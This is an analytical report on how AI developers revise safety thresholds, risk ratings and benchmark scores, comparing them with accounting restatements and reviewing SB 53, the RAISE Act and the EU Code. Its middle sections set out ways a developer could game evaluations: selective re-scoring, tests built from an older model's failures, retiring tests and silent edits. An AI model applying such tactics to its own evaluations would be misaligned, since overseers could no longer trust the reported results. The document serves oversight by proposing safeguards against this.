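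Suppose models used to improve by 10 points a year on some scale. The easy gains run out, and without AI's help the pace would fall to 5, but AI keeps it at 10. This meets the doubling test in version 3.1, because 10 is twice 5. Under version 3.4, the pace would also have to reach 20, twice the earlier pace. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and that a steady pace may stay steady. That is a sensible reason, but the revised threshold no longer covers a large contribution by AI like this one.

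If a model crosses this threshold and Anthropic removes important information from the public version of its risk report, at least one external reviewer must examine a fuller version. The revision probably made no difference to this requirement in August, when Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than double.

An earlier change to the research threshold was bigger. Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. Opus 4.6 had been near the old threshold but was well short of the new one, which requires either AI that could replace all of the company's research scientists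 and engineers at a competitive cost or the doubling described above.

### Three moves between "low" and "very low"

A risk rating can also change while the threshold stays put. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic changed three ratings between the same two words, each time for a different reason:

| Rating | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment risk in the Mythos 5 system card | "Low" to "very low", 25 June | The summary did not match the body of the card |
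| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | "Very low" to "low", 14 August | Greater uncertainty after security incidents |
| Chemical and biological risk as of February | "Very low" to "low", 14 August | The February report had overlooked a gap in the safeguards |

The first was a slip in drafting, and Anthropic listed it in the card's changelog.

The second was a changed estimate. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, including the break-ins it had found in its old transcripts. Anthropic had renamed the threshold from "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" to "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", but kept the definition word for word. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because it was less sure of them. Under IAS 8's rule for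 revised estimates, the February rating stays as it was and the new one applies from August.

Even so, it is hard to be certain that only the estimate changed. Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, and would lean towards "medium". Without a definition, such as a range of probabilities, a reader cannot tell whether the risk is higher or the word is being used more strictly.

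The third change corrected an error. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of flagged messages. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) did not cover these platforms.

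Anthropic later searched the transcripts, and a Claude model marked 1,197 of them as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap did any harm, but takes it as a sign that there may be similar gaps.

Anthropic could have found the gap in February by checking its own systems, so this meets the accounting test for an error. Correcting the old rating also prevented a misleading comparison. Anthropic rated chemical and biological risk "low" in August, so leaving the February rating at "very low" would have suggested that the danger had grown in between. The Next Web remarks that safety reports rarely correct their predecessors.

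### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Redefining a threshold involves no such release, so the law does not require a developer to reassess its older models.

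A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the law would indirectly enforce a promise in that framework to reassess every model in service. Such a promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may not be enforceable this way, because Anthropic handles legal requirements in separate compliance documents. For the same reason, rewriting CB-2 in the policy alone might not trigger the 30-day rule.

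New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it requires developers to publish and justify changes but not to reassess earlier models after a change.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give every version of their framework a number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why it changed. They must send updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days. They must also update their report on a model if they have reason to believe their case for accepting its risks no longer holds.

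That last duty comes closest to a rule on reassessment. If a developer tightens a threshold because it has learned that a capability is more dangerous than it thought, its case for releasing an older model with that capability may well no longer hold. If it loosens a threshold, the duty does not apply. The Code also provides for updates every six months on a signatory's most capable models, but it generally exempts models that have not changed, and redefining a threshold does not change the model.

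The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance.

### Should old models keep the old rules?

Grandfathering means keeping a released model under the rules that applied when it was released. This exempts the model from new requirements if the developer later tightens a threshold, but it also keeps the model subject to requirements that no longer apply to newer models if the developer loosens one.

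The practical case for exempting past models from a new threshold starts with the work of retesting them. Finding out whether a model could help to build a weapon can take expert testers and trials with human participants, and the same people are needed to test the next, more capable model. Customers have also built products on the old model, and new filters may break them. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) has sometimes excused companies from recalculating past figures for similar reasons.

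If every stricter threshold immediately put a developer's existing models in breach, the developer would also have an incentive not to tighten its thresholds. A company that can add protections to its older models gradually has less reason to keep a bad definition.

The argument against exempting old models is that a model's danger does not depend on when it came out. Someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the least protected model that is good enough, and if old models are exempt, that person will know where to look. Old models can also become more dangerous after release, as users find better prompts and connect them to new tools. A developer can usually add a filter to any model it still runs on its own servers.

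For stricter thresholds, the objections to permanently grandfathering older models are stronger. The cost of retesting is a good reason to set a deadline, as the AI Act does, but a poor one for a permanent exemption. Retesting also costs less than it might seem, because a developer need not test every old model from scratch. If a newer model is clearly more capable in the relevant field and still falls below the new threshold, the older ones can normally share its result. Anthropic's policy works somewhat like this. Its risk reports, due every three to six months, must cover every publicly deployed model, but Anthropic may assess similar models together.

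For models that people have downloaded, the developer can only publish the new classification and warn the people who use them.

Looser thresholds are harder to judge, because some early thresholds were guesses that turned out too strict. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and adapt as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had come to believe that the capability, at the specified level, did not require them. Keeping such a requirement only for old models would protect nobody. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that the 2026 rewrite is on balance an improvement, because admitting constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. But it also raises the concern that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

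Mowshowitz accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he wants them to need a much stronger justification, especially when a release is pending, and to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count. For a model already in service, a developer could do much of what he asks by keeping the old safeguards on until it has published the model's classification under both wordings, which for Mythos 5 would have taken one more sentence in the system card.

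## How can revisions be gamed, and what limits it?

A developer that writes its own criteria can choose a revision for how it will make the scores look. American companies have a similar choice when they find a mistake in old accounts, because the rules offer a prominent way to correct it and a less noticeable one. Regulators and researchers have studied which one managers choose and why.

### Big R and little r

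If an error was material to the accounts that contained it, the company must reissue those accounts and warn investors not to rely on the old version. Accountants call this a "Big R" restatement. In a "little r" restatement, also called a revision, the company corrects last year's figures when it next publishes them for comparison and adds a note about the error.

Little r is meant for errors that are small in any one year but add up. Suppose a company with a true annual profit of 100 reports 102 for five years. Each year's error is small, but subtracting the total of 10 from this year's profit would cut that profit by a tenth, so the company corrects the earlier years instead.

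Little r restatements rose from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020 (Munter, 2022, *Assessing Materiality*). Part of the rise may reflect better controls and audits, which some people credit for the fall in total restatements every year from 2013 to 2020. But Munter, then acting chief accountant of the SEC, the US securities regulator, warned that some companies' analyses seemed biased towards finding an error immaterial, which lets them avoid a Big R restatement.

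Some companies had argued that investors don't use old accounts, so errors in them can't matter. Others pointed out that their competitors had made the same mistake, or that two errors cancelled out. Munter rejected all of these arguments. The first would excuse almost any old error, and a company has to judge each error by itself before adding them up. AI developers could make the same excuses: nobody reads last year's system card, other developers' judge models had the same bug, and the unsafe responses that the scorer missed roughly balance its false alarms.

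Managers often make such arguments openly. By a common rule of thumb, an error is material if it exceeds 5% of earnings. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, examined companies' correspondence with the SEC and found that managers usually called errors immaterial even though they exceeded this threshold, often by a wide margin. Some argued that the benchmark was too low because earnings had been unusually poor, according to Virginia Tech's *Andrew Acito Quoted in Wall Street Journal*. The SEC only sometimes asks for materiality analyses, so these cases may not be typical.

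### Executives with pay at stake

A clawback policy lets a company recover executives' bonuses if the accounts used to calculate them turn out to be wrong. Many older policies covered Big R restatements but not little r revisions, which gave executives a personal reason to prefer little r. *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) summarises accounting researcher Rachel Thompson's study of whether this affected their choice.

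Thompson checked little r corrections against official guidance and common benchmarks, such as whether the error exceeded 5% of net income, turned a loss into a profit or helped the company meet analysts' forecasts. In her sample, 45% of the corrections met at least one criterion for being material. Among all errors that met a criterion, companies with clawback policies had reported 70.1% as little r, compared with 26.8% at companies without them. The link between clawback policies and little r reporting was stronger for errors that met fewer criteria, where managers had more room to argue that the error was immaterial, and at companies where more of the chief executive's pay depended on performance.

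The published version, *Reporting misstatements as revisions* (Thompson, 2023), has smaller estimates. It called 29% of little r corrections suspect and found that companies were 15% to 29% more likely to report them when managers faced a clawback. That is a much smaller difference than the earlier 70.1% against 26.8%, and the published figures are the ones to rely on.

Even these results don't prove that managers acted in bad faith. Companies with clawback policies may differ from others in ways the study could not measure. Thompson's dissertation, *Revisions Versus Restatements* (2017), also considered whether managers chose little r because they knew that an error was less serious than it looked from outside. She thought this hard to reconcile with her finding that incentives mattered most where the rules left the most discretion. The threat of a clawback was also fairly weak. *Where are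 the Clawbacks?* (Christensen, Gabrielsen and Peterson, 2020) found that companies almost never took pay back, despite thousands of restatements between 2004 and 2019. Executives may still have feared a clawback, or wanted to avoid the bad publicity of a Big R.

The SEC has since removed much of this incentive. Under a rule it adopted in 2022, listed companies need clawback policies that cover both kinds of restatement, which Covington (2022) describes as the most significant departure from the SEC's original proposal. According to Mondaq, SEC staff had reasoned that covering little r restatements would make managers less inclined to choose them. Thomson Reuters reports that Munter added that a significant effect on executives' pay makes an error more likely to need a Big R. By the same logic, a half-point correction to a safety score is material if it moves the model across a release threshold.

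IAS 8 has a stricter rule for deliberate errors. Accounts do not comply with the IASB's standards if they contain even an immaterial error that the company made intentionally to achieve a particular presentation. Suppose a contract limits unsafe responses to 5%, and a model gives 51 unsafe responses to 1,000 prompts. If the developer drops two of the failed prompts, the rate becomes 49 in 998, or 4.9%. A rule like the IASB's would forbid even this small change, but the intention would be difficult to prove.

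### Changing the rules before a release

Anthropic made a change of this kind in May 2025. Its AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, was a set of stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, including protection against theft of the model's weights. On 14 May Anthropic removed employees with access to the systems that process the weights from the list of attackers this protection had to stop, and logged the change as a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

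Critics objected that Anthropic had relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it, and that nobody outside the company knew how many employees had such access. In its defence, Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and applied the standard as a precaution. Records confirm the timing without showing Anthropic's motive. The change may only have made it easier for Anthropic to say that it met ASL-3.

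OpenAI had an even better opportunity to game a revision in 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required the company to halt development of any model with Critical cybersecurity capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework also stated that OpenAI expected to revise it before any model reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework while its unreleased Astra model appeared to be reaching the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

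OpenAI could have raised the threshold, but there is no sign that it did so for Astra. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classified the model as Critical and linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI had also paused some training. A rewrite close to a release is therefore a reason to compare the old and new texts, but it does not by itself prove that a company gamed the revision.

### Choosing what to re-score

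Developers may be tempted to re-score only the models that gain from a revision, because each new score can be correct. When τ²-bench's maintainers fixed its banking tasks, no pass became a fail, so a developer that re-scored only its own model could have gained on its rivals but not lost ground. The maintainers avoided this problem by publishing scores from before and after the fix.

Re-running old models makes selection easier still, because chance alone moves the scores. If a developer re-runs ten unchanged models and chance shifts their scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, about five scores will rise, by an average of 1.6 points. If the developer updates only those five, its models will seem to have improved.

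A developer can also make a new model look better by making its predecessor look worse. Suppose an old and a new model each fail 100 of 1,000 prompts, with only 10 failures in common. If the developer builds a test from the 100 prompts the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one 90%, although they are equally safe.

This can happen without intent to deceive. OpenAI's choice of prompts for its October 2025 tests probably lowered the August model's scores, and its length adjustment for HealthBench put GPT-5.1 behind GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI disclosed both choices. These examples show that such choices can make an older model look worse and that developers have an incentive to exploit this, but they are not evidence that OpenAI did.

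### Dropped tests and mild names for errors

Developers often have good reason to retire a saturated test, meaning one on which models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. But saturation is also a convenient excuse for dropping a test on which the new model has got worse. A fall from 99% to 97% triples the failure rate, even though it looks small. A developer that retires a test should publish the new model's score on it first. If the test takes few resources to run, the developer may as well keep running it to detect further declines.

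The incentive is clear. In a related case, OpenAI stopped rating a whole category of risk, persuasion, in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) pointed out that the company's recent models had already reached "medium" in that category. A rating one level higher could have blocked a launch. But OpenAI announced the change publicly, and the convenient timing doesn't show that its stated reason was false.

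OpenAI's framework also contains a mild example of an error labelled as a clarification. In a change log entry that begins "Clarify approach to establishing safeguard efficacy", OpenAI calls its old approach, which was to repeat capability tests on a model with its safeguards in place, "flawed". This discloses the problem, but a reader who sees "clarify" will not expect the change to affect earlier conclusions, and the log does not list any that relied on the old approach. Whether this was an error in the accounting sense depends on what OpenAI could reasonably have known when it used the method.

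Mislabelling can also make a change of policy look like a simple correction. The "bug fix" to the robot benchmark VLA-Arena, for example, included a new definition of a fall.

### Edits without notice

Silent edits are the best documented of these moves because Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement. Some of the changes favoured a competitor, so self-interest does not explain them all.

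A change log can also omit changes. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the 2025 framework overall but criticised OpenAI for dropping a commitment to test fine-tuned models (models given further training for a particular purpose). According to a footnote in the new framework, a fine-tuned version of a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think its capabilities have grown significantly. None of the twelve entries in the change log mentions this. OpenAI calls the entries "key changes", so it does not claim that the list is complete, but most readers will probably treat it as complete.

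### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI's reasoning is that such a release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. It must first confirm rigorously that the release has happened, and may then adjust its requirements only if it:

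- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement, gives a shorter version that leaves out the duty to share information.

The clause is better than a quiet revision because it sets conditions in advance and requires a public statement. It also leaves the thresholds unchanged, so a High model would still be rated High. If two developers both adopted it, they could not take turns lowering their safeguards below each other's, since each would have to stay more protective than the other.

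But a single developer with no safeguards could give all the others a reason to lower theirs, and any safeguards at all would be "more protective" than that developer's. The main constraint is then the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI itself assesses whether that condition is met. Once a dangerous model was available, each developer might decide that its own contribution to the risk was small, even if several such decisions together made the risk much worse. The clause makes gaming possible, but that does not show that OpenAI has done it.

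### When re-scoring punishes the careful

Strict rules might also discourage good behaviour. Suppose a developer widens its definition of harm and re-scores model A, whose unsafe rate rises from 4% to 9%. A rival with an equally unsafe model keeps the old definition and still reports 4%. If customers leave for the rival, the first developer may not widen its definition again. It might also start deleting responses after each release so that nobody can re-score them.

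Acito suggested that the US SEC has a similar worry and rarely challenges managers' judgements directly because frequent challenges could make them too cautious and lead to unnecessary restatements. Thompson's study suggests that penalising Big R restatements has a different side effect, pushing managers towards little r restatements.

This prediction is plausible for AI, but there is some evidence against it. OpenAI chose to publish the August 2025 model's poor scores on emotional reliance and mental health, but alongside the much better scores of that model's replacement. A company will find it harder to widen a definition when its newest model fails.

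Readers and regulators can help by treating a re-scored figure differently from a corrected error. The 9% doesn't show that the developer was careless if it had no reason to test for the new harm earlier. But if developers are blamed only for errors, they have a reason to call their errors something else. The SEC addressed the same problem by attaching the same consequence to both kinds of restatement. The equivalent here would be to require the same disclosure for every revision, whatever the developer calls it: the old figure, the new figure, the reason, and some of the relabelled responses where they are safe to share. Outsiders could then judge whether the developer's label is accurate.

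A developer should be worse off for deleting test responses than for keeping them. It could commit to a retention period before testing, and mark any score whose responses can no longer be re-scored. Buyers could then treat a model with a marked score as untested under the new criteria.

### What the remedies prevent and cost

| Remedy | What it mainly prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for changes, fixed in advance | Narrowing a definition for a pending release | Useful changes have to wait too |
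| A period of reporting under both criteria | Hiding the effect of a revision | Scoring everything twice, and explaining two figures |
| Re-scoring all models or none | Updating only the models that gain | Expensive grading, and gaps where responses are missing |
| Outside approval | Changes that only the developer finds convincing | Time, confidential access and scarce experts |
| Redlines and change trackers | Silent edits | Many harmless changes to sort through |

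Rules fixed in advance have to cover timing as well as procedure. Under the rules Anthropic adopted in 2024, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also promised to update the public text before a change takes effect and to record the differences, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. A company can follow all these steps and still loosen a standard a week before a release.

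A better rule would freeze the criteria when a model's final tests begin and apply any looser version only to the next model. Stricter criteria and corrections of errors could take effect immediately. If a revision is looser in one respect and stricter in another, as Anthropic's rewrite of its novel-weapons threshold was, the developer could classify the pending model under both wordings and follow the stricter result.

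Reporting under both criteria would fill the empty cell in the first section's table, model B's count under the old criteria. If B was worse than model A by the old standard and better by the new one, the developer would have to show both results. The extra grading costs little if a judge model does it, but a lot if it takes human experts. The developer should decide at the start when reporting under both criteria will end, or it could stop reporting the old figures as soon as they become unflattering.

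A rule to re-score all models or none works only if the developer chooses before seeing the results. Otherwise it can choose "all" when the new scores are good and "none" when they are bad. When a revision corrects an error, the developer should re-score every model whose responses it still has and list the models it cannot re-score. IAS 8 similarly requires a company that corrects an error to also correct its historical summaries, as far back as is practicable.

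Outside approval could catch the widest range of abuses, but its value depends on what the outsider may examine. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether someone could fine-tune its open model gpt-oss-120b to reach a High capability level, and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI limited these to better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities or additional tests, and required them to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days with obtainable data. These limits probably made the review more useful before a launch, but they excluded recommendations about where OpenAI had set the threshold.

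The reviewer's expertise matters too. In Thompson's dissertation, auditors who specialised in a company's industry were less likely to let the company use its discretion to avoid a Big R, but being one of the four largest audit firms made no difference. Internal approval is a weaker check. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews changes to the framework. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, though the board can reverse them.

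A redline, which is a copy with every change marked, makes silent edits difficult and takes almost no effort to make. It works best when the developer publishes it, but outsiders can make their own by comparing saved copies. ConductAtlas (2026), an independent tracker, recorded a revision to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card on 5 September 2026, but the change was to the links to related articles. A July alert about OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet California's law and the EU code, had a similar cause, according to ConductAtlas. The tracker correctly rated both changes low in severity, but anyone who gets enough alerts like these may stop reading them. In August it recorded a real reorganisation of OpenAI's safety page, in which newer material replaced several older documents that ConductAtlas lists, including the April 2025 framework.

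Trackers can miss edits that a developer reverses between two saved copies, as OpenAI did with one of Astra's hallucination scores. They also compare only what is public, so if a developer rewrites a private rubric, the published page may not change.
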